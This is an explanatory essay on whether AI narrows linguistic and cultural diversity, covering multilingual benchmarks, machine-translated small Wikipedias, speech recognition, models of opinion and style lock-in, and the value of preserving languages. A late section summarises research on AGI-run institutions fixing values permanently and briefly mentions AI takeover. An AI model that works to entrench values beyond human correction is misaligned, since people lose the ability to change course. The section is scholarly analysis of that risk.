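Bilingual people have a reason to use whichever language AI handles better, but the best models now handle widely spoken languages almost as well as English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, compares models' scores on a general-knowledge test in 14 languages with their scores in English. Claude Fable 5.2 did worst in Yoruba, but still reached 98.5% of its English score. The smaller Haiku 5.5 reached only 87%, so people who rely on cheaper models face a wider gap.

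Two other recent tests measured different skills. *DeepSEA* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages, and *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests AI agents in English and ten other languages.

| Task | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 (Southeast Asian languages with little digital text) |
| Questions about a passage | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 | 81.7 (the same group) |
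| Agent tasks, success within three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 (average of ten languages) |

The agent was also less consistent outside English. When it had to succeed on all three attempts, the gap between its English and non-English scores grew from 9.1 points to 17.5, though flaws in the translated tasks may explain part of the difference.

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but its score also fell the most in other languages, by about a fifth. The gap between English and another language was generally wider when that language had less digital material. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), however, three popular models understood several Romance languages better than English. People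 outperformed the models in all 12 languages tested.

General-knowledge tests can also make a model look better at a language than it is, because a model can pick the right answer in a language it writes badly. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that most of the mistakes they examined on such tests were errors of fact or logic. The models had usually understood the question and then reasoned in English.

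Skorobogat and colleagues instead had models translate English texts into other languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Leading open models scored above 88 for languages with plenty of digital text and below 50 for those with little. A score below 80 normally means a person should check the translation. Some texts passed through several languages in turn, so errors had more chances to build up. But the scores matched users' ratings of six models much better than the knowledge tests did.

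None of the languages in Anthropic's comparison is endangered, and models do much worse in some that are. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of Irish grammar. Fluent speakers were right 90.1% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5, 73.5%. *ELR-1000* (2025) tested translation from endangered and Indigenous languages of India. Most models did better in Khortha and Sadri but failed almost completely in Ho, Mundari and Kaman Mishmi, often inventing fluent text that had little to do with the original. Newer models have probably improved, though perhaps not much in languages with hardly any text to learn from.

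AI's poor performance in a language can draw people away from it only if they would otherwise have used that language for the task. Someone who speaks Ho at home but has always written to officials in Hindi doesn't use Ho any less by asking a chatbot for help in Hindi. The danger is greater for languages like Irish and Welsh, which are now used in schools and offices, because their speakers could gradually switch to English for tasks such as writing emails.

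### Mistakes in small Wikipedias

Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast for Greenland, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia about five years ago and began by deleting almost everything in it. He thought this was the site's only chance of surviving, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close it. The committee explained in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible and that translation software had often filled them with nonsense.

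Other small editions have the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada. It estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

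These errors can spread because developers train models on Wikipedia. In 2022, a German research team found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages. A model that learns from bad translations produces more of them, people paste these into Wikipedia, and the next model learns from them too. The rest of the web may not be much better. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that in less common languages, machine translations made up most of the translated text online. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

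Developers can filter out some of this material. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) removed text in the wrong script and duplicate or nearly identical articles from every edition except the English one. This eliminated 29% of the articles but only 12% of the text. The search for exact duplicates alone removed almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's articles, and many of those removed consisted of a single word meaning "reference". Models trained on the filtered text did about as well as, or better than, models trained on the full text.

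Some small Wikipedia editions are good. Of the languages with the fewest digital resources, 113 had editions in the top quality group, which suggests that dedicated volunteers maintain them. But the quality filters mostly catch repetition and text in the wrong script. A page of original sentences in the right alphabet would pass even if no speaker could understand it, and newer AI models are better at producing such pages.

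A bad Wikipedia is harder to connect with the loss of speakers. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but in two decades only one or two of them contributed to its Wikipedia. Speakers could use Greenlandic with their children without ever opening the site. Errors in its articles matter more where learners and teachers depend on written material, because a learner may not recognize a bad sentence.

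### Children who talk to machines

Hualapai children in Peach Springs began speaking English at home long before they could talk to a chatbot. Television and radio could already bring English into the home, but an AI assistant or a talking toy can also answer a child.

In NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026), Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe in Michigan, describes noticing in a toy store that there were toys that teach in English but none that teach in Anishinaabemowin, the group of languages that includes Potawatomi and Ojibwe. Fewer than 10,000 people speak these languages in the United States, along with about 25,000 in Canada. Boyer's grandmother is among the last fluent speakers of their dialect. Boyer responded by developing small robots that speak Anishinaabemowin.

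A child hears much less of an endangered home language if an English-speaking assistant replaces conversations with a grandmother who speaks it, but no less if the assistant replaces English cartoons. Children can also learn from using the assistant that it responds to English and not to their home language. No one has yet measured either effect on the transmission of an endangered language. Researchers could do so by recording how much of each language children hear and speak at home before and after their family starts using an assistant.

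### Translating instead of switching

AI could also weaken one of the main reasons people give up a language. With a translator on his phone, a Gaelic-speaking fisherman could sell his catch without learning English. The translation would only have to be good enough for him to make the sale.

Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports that Google Translate has over a billion users a month and covers nearly 250 languages, which leaves out well over 90% of the world's languages. Meta has built a system that Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, describe as the first to support more than 1,600 languages.

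Translation quality varies widely across those languages. Meta's system can translate from all 1,600 with at least some success, but into only about 1,200. It translates from just over 400 well enough to meet its developers' standard, twice as many as earlier models did. For many of the rarest languages, the researchers had to rely on Bible translations for testing, which show little about how well the system would translate a phone call to an electricity company.

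Models generally understand small languages better than they write them. A clinic might therefore be able to use AI to understand a patient's description of her symptoms, but not to give her reliable advice in her own language. For that, she would still need to know the larger language or have a relative who speaks it. The patients who most need a translation are also the least able to check it against the original, and Colliander also reports experts' warnings that mistakes become harder to spot as translations sound more natural.

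Even perfect translation would remove only some of the pressure to abandon an endangered language. Parents also think about school, friends and marriage when they choose a language for their children. Few people want to make friends through a translation app, so a child whose classmates speak another language will want to learn it.

### Machines that understand speech

Many small languages have little or no writing, so speech recognition tools may help their speakers more than chatbots do. These tools can make recordings of elders searchable, add subtitles to videos and let people dictate messages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a speech recognition system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had handled before.

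The researchers measured the system's character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the correct text. They set 10% as a rough standard of quality, and the system met it in 78% of the 1,570 languages in one broad test. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much transcribed speech was available for training.

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Languages meeting the standard |
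|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

Even a 10% character error rate leaves a transcript that needs a lot of correction. If errors fall at random, only 59% of five-letter words will be entirely right (0.9⁵). At 18%, the average for languages with the least training data, the figure drops to 37%. Real errors tend to cluster, so more words would probably be right. Such a transcript could help someone find a story in an archive, but a person who knows the language would have to correct it before a school could use it.

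Accuracy also varies with the kind of recording. One version of the system got 2.9% of characters wrong in a collection of mostly religious recordings, and 20.3% wrong in recordings that Meta had commissioned from native speakers. The second collection includes harder languages, which explains some of the difference, but clear readings of scripture are also easier to transcribe than everyday conversation.

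Communities can add a language themselves by giving the system a few recordings with transcripts. To test this, Keren and colleagues trained a version without 32 of the languages, then gave it ten examples of each. It got 14.4% of characters wrong on average, compared with 26.3% for the best system without examples. For German, one of the languages left out, the model transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") with one letter missing when given examples, and as "vas komt als nekstes" without them.

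Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own tools because it wanted Māori to control them. In 2018 it persuaded about 2,500 people to read phrases aloud, and within ten days they had recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku reports that its system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. Those figures can be compared with Meta's only if both count the same kind of error in similar recordings. Handling mixed speech is valuable because bilingual people often switch languages within a sentence.

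Te Hiku and Meta also made different choices about ownership. Meta paid local speakers for recordings and released its models for anyone to use. Te Hiku restricts access to its recordings through a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, so that outside companies can't take the data and sell products back to the people who supplied it. Open release reaches more languages quickly, but community control may do more to persuade people to contribute in places where governments once punished children for speaking their language.

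### Why a tool does not produce speakers

No study has yet shown that AI has raised or lowered the number of people who speak any language, or the number of parents who pass one on. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, many countries count speakers once a decade at most, and a child who grows up without a language today may not have children of their own until the 2050s.

Research on language policy gives some reason for caution about language software. Bromham and colleagues found that officially recognized languages were no less endangered on average, and neither were languages in countries with a policy of supporting minority languages in schools. They conclude that bilingual education works only if governments are committed to it and community members bring the language into the classroom. Software could fail in the same way, by making a language available on every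 phone without giving anyone a new reason to speak it.

A child becomes a native speaker through years of conversation with people who use the language for everything. A tool can help by giving a hesitant parent the right word or making the language seem modern to a teenager, but the parent still has to speak it and the child has to want to answer in it.

Even a fairly successful tool might have a small effect. In the earlier example, a language has 10,000 speakers and 60% of children learn it. If a new tool reached half of the children who would otherwise not learn the language, and a fifth of those it reached learned it as a result, the share would rise to 64%. After three generations there would be about 2,620 speakers instead of 2,160, and the language would still be disappearing.

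Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) argues that AI will do nothing about the privilege and conceit that endanger languages. It discusses small languages such as Manegacha, whose speakers have seen the city of Rongwo expand onto their land. Communities like theirs usually have no access to the political institutions that could improve their situation, and a speech recognizer won't give them that access. The argument is strong for people in that position, but weaker for families who are free to use their language and find it inconvenient, since software can make it more convenient.

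AI may help most dependably with documentation. About a third of the 1,500 languages in Bromham and colleagues' forecast have little or no documentation, though most still have living speakers. A linguist who spends weeks transcribing a few hours of tape could transcribe far more if software produced a rough draft and a speaker corrected it. But the software makes the most mistakes on the languages with the least documentation, and the speakers who could correct it are often old.

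## Whether the narrowing could become permanent

A language that dies without a record cannot come back. Most of the narrowing that researchers have traced to AI is easier to undo, because a writer who stops using the chatbot can return to an older style the same day. The narrowing would last only if something kept people from going back to their earlier ways, or if those ways were lost.

### A loop that returns people's own opinions

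Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and models could keep people's opinions from changing, because people grow surer of their opinions when a model repeats them.

In their mathematical model, *N* agents (one AI and *N* − 1 people) try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the average temperature of a lake. In every round, each person takes an imperfect measurement and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and sends the result to everyone. People don't talk to one another. Each person mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimate. They therefore count their own opinion twice and pass the extra confidence on to the AI.

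The damage depends on trust, which here means the weight that one agent gives to another's stated confidence. With a trust of 1, an agent takes the other's confidence at face value, as if it were the agent's own. With a trust of 0.1, it counts only a tenth of it. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group is certain to settle on a false belief when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

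To see why, suppose 100 people each have one unit of confidence, and the people and the AI each give the other's confidence a weight of 0.2. The AI takes 0.2 units from each person, or 20 in total, and each person then takes a fifth of that, or 4, from the AI. Each person's one unit has come back as four, and after the next round it comes back as sixteen. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing. If the weight is 0.1, one unit comes back as exactly one. At this threshold, people become overconfident but still reach the truth. At any lower weight, the recycled confidence shrinks with each round.

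Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people any trust above 0.1 is enough. But this assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence, as a judge might with independent witnesses. If it only averages its users' confidence, its trust in each of 100 people is 1/100, and the left side of the formula is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The same is true with a billion users if each gets a billionth of the weight. The researchers concede in a note that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows.

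Real models probably fall somewhere between adding and averaging. A model that imitates text roughly reproduces how common each opinion is, but preference training can exaggerate a majority, as in the earlier example where 60% support became 98% of a model's answers. People are also often right to trust an AI more than themselves, for instance about the dose of a drug, but on such questions the AI usually has better sources than its users' opinions, such as clinical trials. The researchers acknowledge that independent sources of knowledge and fact-checking work against lock-in, and that how these interact with the loop is an open question.

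The theorem also counts any value that is not exactly right as false, so a "false" belief may be nearly true. The earliest measurements largely determine where the group ends up, and the average of 100 independent measurements typically has a tenth of the error of a single one. The group's error would be large, though, if its first guesses all leaned the same way, as opinions about slavery did for most of history.

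The theorem concerns factual beliefs, such as the temperature of the lake, which has a true value that anyone can measure. No dialect or cuisine is true in that sense. The theorem also doesn't separate varied societies from uniform ones, because everyone comes to agree in either case, on the truth below the threshold and on something else above it. Above the threshold, people lose the ability to learn from new evidence. That loss is close to MacAskill's worry about uncorrected mistakes, but it gives little direct reason to expect fewer languages or customs.

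The equations also imply that the group can escape. If trust on both sides fell from 0.2 to 0.05, each unit of confidence would come back as a quarter of a unit. The recycled confidence would then shrink as fast as it had grown, and new measurements would eventually outweigh it. A person whose own experience kept contradicting the AI would probably lose some trust in it, but the basic model holds trust constant.

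### Simulated people and real conversations

To test the idea on opinions in ordinary language, the researchers had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play members of the public. Another copy played an expert who secretly had no information beyond the players' own opinions. The players discussed four topics from Reddit's debate forum Change My View, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the expert summarized the group's opinions and the players updated their own. On all four topics, the players converged on a view near one end of the range.

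This shows that the loop can occur among agents that are told to trust an expert and have no other evidence. People may not be that deferential, so the researchers also examined WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website that gave them access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were on the tree. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

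The results were mixed. Over the year, these concepts became less varied in messages to GPT-4 but more varied in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version, because gradual shifts in who uses the site are less able to explain a sudden change. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. At one switch, however, the drop was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and variety seemed to rise on another. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of those results were significant.

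Even a clear drop would not show that the loop caused it. A new version may attract different questions because it has different abilities, whether or not it learned anything from users. A year also leaves little time for the loop to work, since people have to change their views because of one version, and their changed views have to enter the training data of the next. Qiu and colleagues write that they don't yet know why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments with their own users.

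### Writers who drift toward a shared model

A newer model deals with style rather than facts, so it is closer to what most studies of AI and writing have measured. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe each author's style by how often the author uses various features, such as particular words or constructions. Each author also has a preferred style, which never changes. Whenever authors write with AI, they move part of the way toward a compromise between their own preference and the AI's style. They end up at

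settled style = (1 − *k*) × own preference + *k* × AI's style

where *k* is conformity, from 0 for an author who ignores the AI to 1 for one who copies it completely.

Suppose two authors, Ana and Ben, can write either "because" or "since". Without the AI, Ana would choose "because" 80% of the time and Ben 20%. The AI chooses it 90% of the time, and both authors have a conformity of 0.9. Ana settles at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9, which is 0.89, and Ben settles at 0.83. If the developer then keeps retraining the AI on what the two of them write, the AI's style moves until it matches the average of their preferences, 0.5, and the authors' choices move with it.

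| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Writing with a fixed AI | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Writing with an AI retrained on both | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Retraining changes the norm and even removes the AI's original bias toward "because", but the gap between the authors stays at 0.06. This makes the feedback loop look less dangerous than many people fear, though the result holds exactly only when everyone conforms equally. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with different levels of conformity, retraining a shared AI on their writing left less variety than keeping the AI fixed.

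Nothing in this model is permanent either. Ana still prefers to write "because" 80% of the time, so if she stopped conforming, she would return to that rate. If she closed a tenth of the remaining gap with each text, she would be about nine-tenths of the way back after 22 texts, no matter how long she had conformed.

The narrowing can become permanent only if a new generation has different preferences. Suppose Ana's and Ben's children grow up preferring the styles their parents settled on, 0.89 and 0.83, and then write with the same fixed AI. The children settle at 0.899 and 0.893, so the original gap of 0.6 has shrunk to 0.006. If the AI then disappeared, neither family would have its original preference to return to. Lower conformity slows the narrowing considerably. At a conformity of 0.3, each generation keeps 70% of the gap, so about a third of the original gap remains after three generations.

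Children learn from friends and invent expressions of their own as well as copying their parents, and each invention adds variety that the calculation leaves out. Researchers could therefore test for permanence by checking whether people who grew up with AI still write differently from one another when they write without it. The first children to learn to write with chatbots are only now becoming old enough for such a study.

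### Why conformity can persist when it harms everyone

People might go on conforming even if they all disliked the result. Thejaswi and colleagues show this with a model in which each writer has three motives. Writers gain from sounding like the AI, because readers and employers find that style clear and polished. They lose something when they depart from the style they prefer. They also gain from being distinguishable from other writers. When one writer moves toward the AI's style, others who write that way stand out less, but the first writer has no reason to take their loss into account.

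In a numerical example, the reward for sounding like the AI has a weight of 2, the other two motives have a weight of 1 each, and the authors' quirks are unrelated to one another. Each author then does best by going halfway to the AI's style, whatever the others do. The table gives the resulting payoffs, scaled to whole numbers.

| | Other authors keep their own style | Other authors go halfway |
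|---|---|---|
| Author keeps own style | 0 | −3 |
| Author goes halfway | 2 | −1 |

Each author moves halfway and gets −1, although all would have got 0 if none had moved. An author who refuses to conform when the others do gets the worst result, −3. The shared outcome is a small version of Ord's dystopia that nobody wants.

Thejaswi and colleagues define the "price of monoculture" as the variety that would exist in the best outcome for everyone, divided by the variety that results when authors choose for themselves. They measure variety by squared distances between styles, so when all authors are alike in their motives,

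price of monoculture = (share of own style kept in the best outcome / share kept in practice)²

In the example, authors would ideally keep all of their own style but keep only half, so the price is 4. A price of 1 means that nothing is lost. The price has no upper limit and can become very high when authors value standing out from others but care little about staying true to their own style. If nobody values distinctiveness, the price is 1 and conformity is just useful standardization.

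The price is a ratio between levels of variety, so a high price does not by itself mean great harm. The researchers calculate the loss of well-being separately, and nobody has yet measured how much real authors care about each motive. The trap also lasts only as long as the rewards do. If readers tired of polished, uniform prose and began to prefer writing with an individual voice, authors would have a reason to change back.

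### What remains after people stop using AI

Both models predict that people recover when they stop trusting or imitating AI. The longest experiment on this, by Liu and colleagues, followed 61 university students for a month. On the first day, all the students worked alone. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT to think of unusual uses for everyday objects and new features for products, while the other 30 did the same tasks without it. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge. The table gives the average similarity in meaning between students' answers about everyday objects.

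| Day | ChatGPT group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, everyone alone | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 6, average, one group with ChatGPT | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 7, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30, everyone alone | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The extra similarity fell from an average of 0.13 to 0.03 as soon as people no longer had ChatGPT, but a month later it was 0.06. Liu and colleagues conclude that people keep thinking more alike even after their creativity returns to normal.

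Oddly, the gap doubled during weeks without the experiment's ChatGPT sessions, when one would expect a habit to fade. The objects differed from day to day, so the sponge on day 30 may have produced a larger gap than the object on day 7. Another measure, of how widely the answers were scattered, showed no difference on day 7 and a clear one on day 30. The follow-up also tested each student on only one task. Such a small study can suggest that some effect remains after a month, but not whether the effect is permanent or slowly fading.

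*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), which describes a pair of randomized experiments, reports that the effect depended on the type of help. People who had received strategies for finding ideas from a model later produced less varied sets of ideas without it. A strategy is easier to remember and reuse than a finished answer, so models that teach people how to think may have more lasting effects than models that do the work for them. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer compare the narrowing to fixation, the well-known effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different. One way to overcome fixation is to look at other examples, but these have to be available.

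### Loops without people

Computer scientists can run a loop between machines for as long as they like, which they cannot do with people. In a study published in *Patterns* in December 2025, Hintze and colleagues had two AI models play a version of the game of telephone. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a short prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described it. The generator then drew a new picture from that description, and the cycle repeated. One of the 100 prompts was about a person alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

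All 700 runs, each with 100 rounds, converged on 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, according to the study's abstract. Hintze had expected the pictures to stay fairly close to the prompts. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". Making the models' choices more random did not prevent the convergence. In runs of 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes stayed with one motif for a long time and then jumped to another generic one, according to Particle News' *AI image loops collapse into 12 generic motifs, study finds*.

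Ana's and Ben's preferences kept pulling them back toward where they started. The loops lost their starting points because the machines had no preferences of that kind, and no person rejected a dull picture or asked for the book again. The experiment is therefore a better model of the future Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which machines make culture for one another, than of people who use AI as a tool. It also doesn't show how many pictures people would have to add to keep the loop varied.

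Text models can get into a similar loop when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Thejaswi and colleagues cite research showing that repeated training of this kind can degrade a model, and that the losses include the rarest material in the original data. Suppose each new model trains only on the previous model's output, and a regional phrase appears half as often in what it writes as in its training text. After ten generations, the phrase would be about a thousandth as common as it was originally (1/2¹⁰).

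Keeping human writing in the training data stops this decline. If half of every training set is the original human text, the frequency of the phrase levels off where

frequency = ½ × original frequency + ½ × ½ × frequency

which gives two-thirds of the original frequency. That is still a loss, but it does not grow. Developers have vast amounts of English from before ChatGPT, so they can use this safeguard whenever they choose. They have much less human writing to fall back on in small languages.

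### What people have managed to bring back

Some losses that looked final have been reversed. For some 1,700 years no community spoke Hebrew as its everyday mother tongue, but millions of people now speak it from childhood. Wampanoag, an Indigenous language of southeastern Massachusetts, lost its last fluent speakers in the 19th century. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe, began to reconstruct it and studied linguistics with Ken Hale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her daughter became its first native speaker in more than a century.

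Both revivals depended on written records. Jews had never stopped praying, studying and writing in Hebrew, so its revivers could draw on a living literature. The Wampanoag had a Bible translation printed in 1663, along with letters and deeds their ancestors had written. Where those records had gaps, Baird and other linguists could compare related languages that people still spoke.

These sources could not supply what nobody had written down. A deed records who owned a field but not how a grandmother teased a child, and comparison with related languages can suggest how a word sounded but not what people associated with it. Speakers of modern Hebrew created new jokes, slang and endearments of their own. The revival of Hebrew, the most successful in history, also helped displace several other languages. Hebrew became a common language for immigrants, and many of their children stopped speaking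 Yiddish, Ladino or Arabic.

Revival is also rare, and no other language has come back on the scale of Hebrew. People have to want it enough to raise children in a language that almost nobody else speaks, and they need records to learn it from. By Bromham and colleagues' figures, about 500 of the languages likely to stop being spoken this century have little or no documentation. Unless someone documents them, they could disappear with almost no chance of revival. Of the losses considered here, this one seems the most likely to be permanent, and it doesn't depend on a feedback loop.

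Prose styles, by contrast, are easy to recover. Libraries hold billions of pages that people wrote before chatbots existed, and anyone who misses the way people wrote in 1950 can learn it from them. The common style would last only if people stopped wanting any other, but if that happened, having the alternatives in an archive would not make people want them.

### Institutions that could hold values in place

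A much stronger argument for permanence relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that can do all the work an institution needs to survive. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could preserve a detailed set of values without error, and that an institution run by AGI systems could pursue those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up and defend such an institution, it could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

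Past institutions changed because their founders died and their successors interpreted the rules differently. An institution run by an AGI could store exact copies of it in many places. When a difficult case arose, the institution could start up an untouched copy of the original and ask what it would decide. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

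The institution could also take a vote among several copies, in case the values of one had drifted. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. But voting doesn't help when all the copies share a weakness. In a comment on the summary, Wei Dai imagined a civilization devoted to maximizing happiness, in which an AI discovers a convincing but faulty argument for changing what it produces. If all the copies reason the same way, they will all accept the argument. Finnveden broadly agreed. An institution could avoid the danger by forbidding all philosophy that might change its values, though it would still have to recognize which reasoning was dangerous.

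MacAskill adds ways values could persist without such an institution. Rulers who no longer aged would never have to hand over power. He imagines Stalin making copies of his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could make their faith immune to any future evidence, and social pressure might lead many others to make themselves permanently unable to consider whatever their community finds abhorrent. People who did this would lack the means of recovery that Ana and Ben had, because their underlying preferences would change along with their behavior.

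To make cultural narrowing permanent, this route needs four premises that the evidence about chatbots does not supply:

1. People build AGI and learn to give it the values they choose, which Finnveden and colleagues think possible but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do.
2. A group with enough power wants to fix its values and gives up the chance to change its mind.
3. No outsider can overthrow the arrangement, because one power dominates the world or because defense has become much easier than attack.
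4. The values that it fixes leave little room for other ways of life.

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such stability is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders could never alter. But they think values might stabilize without much effort if people stopped dying, new inventions stopped disrupting society, and AI systems served every set of values equally well. MacAskill is more willing to estimate, and expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

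The fourth premise gets the least attention, yet it decides whether lock-in would be bad for diversity, since lock-in could also preserve diversity permanently. A permanent constitution that guaranteed schooling in every surviving language would protect those languages as reliably as a different one would suppress them. If defense became much easier than attack, hundreds of small societies could keep their customs forever because no neighbor could conquer them. MacAskill suggests that this could happen once people settle other star systems.

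Narrowing caused by chatbots is reversible by itself, but it could become permanent if a lock-in of this kind happened before it faded. People who shared the same assumptions would more easily agree on one set of values for everybody, and fewer of them would notice what those values left out. Institutions could then preserve a uniformity that might otherwise have faded within two generations. People who think AGI is decades away therefore have more reason to expect diversity to recover than those who expect AGI within a few years.

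## How much value a narrower culture would lose

Even a permanent loss of variety would matter little if what disappeared had close substitutes or if nobody would ever want it back. Economists have studied this problem for endangered species and wilderness, and much of their work also applies to languages and customs.

### Close relatives and isolated languages

The effective number ignores how different the items in a set are. The economist Martin Weitzman avoided this by starting from the distance between each pair of items, an approach set out in *On Diversity* (Weitzman, 1992). In *What to Preserve* (Weitzman, 1993), he applied it to the world's fifteen species of crane. The diversity *V* of a set *S* is

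*V*(*S*) = the largest value, over all members *i*, of [*V*(*S* without *i*) + distance from *i* to its closest relative in the rest of *S*]

A set with only one member gets a fixed starting value.

The distances between languages in this example are invented. Irish and Scottish Gaelic are closely related, so they are 10 apart. Basque has no known living relatives, so it is 80 from each of them. A single language has a starting value of 100.

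| Surviving languages | Diversity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 + 80 + 10 = 190 | 0 |
| Irish and Basque | 100 + 80 = 180 | 10 |
| Irish and Gaelic | 100 + 10 = 110 | 80 |
| Basque only | 100 | 90 |

Losing Gaelic removes 10 units of value, while losing Basque removes 80. Once Gaelic is gone, Irish has no close relative left, so losing Irish would also remove 80. A series of losses can therefore look minor until the last member of a family disappears.

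*Tongues on the EDGE* uses a related method from conservation biology to decide which languages to save first, giving priority to endangered ones with few close relatives. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that the researchers ranked 350 of the more than 1,200 languages in the Austronesian family, which is spread across Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

Weitzman's approach can favor helping the safer of two relatives. Africa's two crowned cranes are closely related to each other and distant from all other cranes. Weitzman put their chances of dying out in the wild within 50 years at 19% and 6%. Suppose conservationists could make the safer species one percentage point more likely to survive by making the other one point less likely to. The chance that both survive would fall slightly, from 76.14% to 76%, but the chance of losing both would fall from 1.14% to 1%. Expected diversity would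 rise, because losing both would end a lineage. Someone who cared only about diversity might likewise strengthen Irish before rescuing Gaelic, unless Gaelic was much cheaper to help.

Few people care only about diversity, and Weitzman didn't think they should. His later rule for setting priorities, from *The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman, 1998), leaves room for other kinds of value. As Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains, it ranks each species by

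priority = (distinctiveness + other value) × gain in chance of survival / cost

The other value of a panda includes people's delight in pandas, and the other value of a language would include everything that only its speakers can do with it. Anyone who agrees with Nowak about jokes, endearments and poems will value Gaelic highly despite its similarity to Irish, so distinctiveness may hardly affect the ranking.

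The diversity measure also does not depend on how many people use each item. If 85% of writers adopt one prose style and three other styles keep 5% each, *V* does not change. It falls only when a style disappears, and then only slightly, because English prose styles are similar to one another. By this standard, most of the narrowing that researchers have traced to AI causes little loss, while the disappearance of an isolated language would cause far more.

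### What it is worth to wait

People may later discover that something they gave up was valuable. When a loss is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, as Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They were writing about land that a developer could build on now or later, but the reasoning also applies to a language.

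Suppose a government is thinking of closing the last schools that teach in a small language, which would end the language for good. Closing them is worth 45 in this generation and 45 in the next. Keeping them open is worth 30 in this generation. By the next generation, people will know whether the language is worth 100 to them (a 40% chance) or 10 (a 60% chance).

| Policy | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
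| Close now | 45 + 45 = 90 |
| Keep open in both generations | 30 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 76 |
| Keep open now and decide later | 30 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 45 = 97 |

Waiting is better than either of the first two policies, because the next generation can keep the language if it proves valuable and close the schools if it doesn't. An official who compared only those two policies would close the schools. The option value is the 21 (97 − 76) that the ability to learn before deciding adds to the value of keeping the schools open now. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk.

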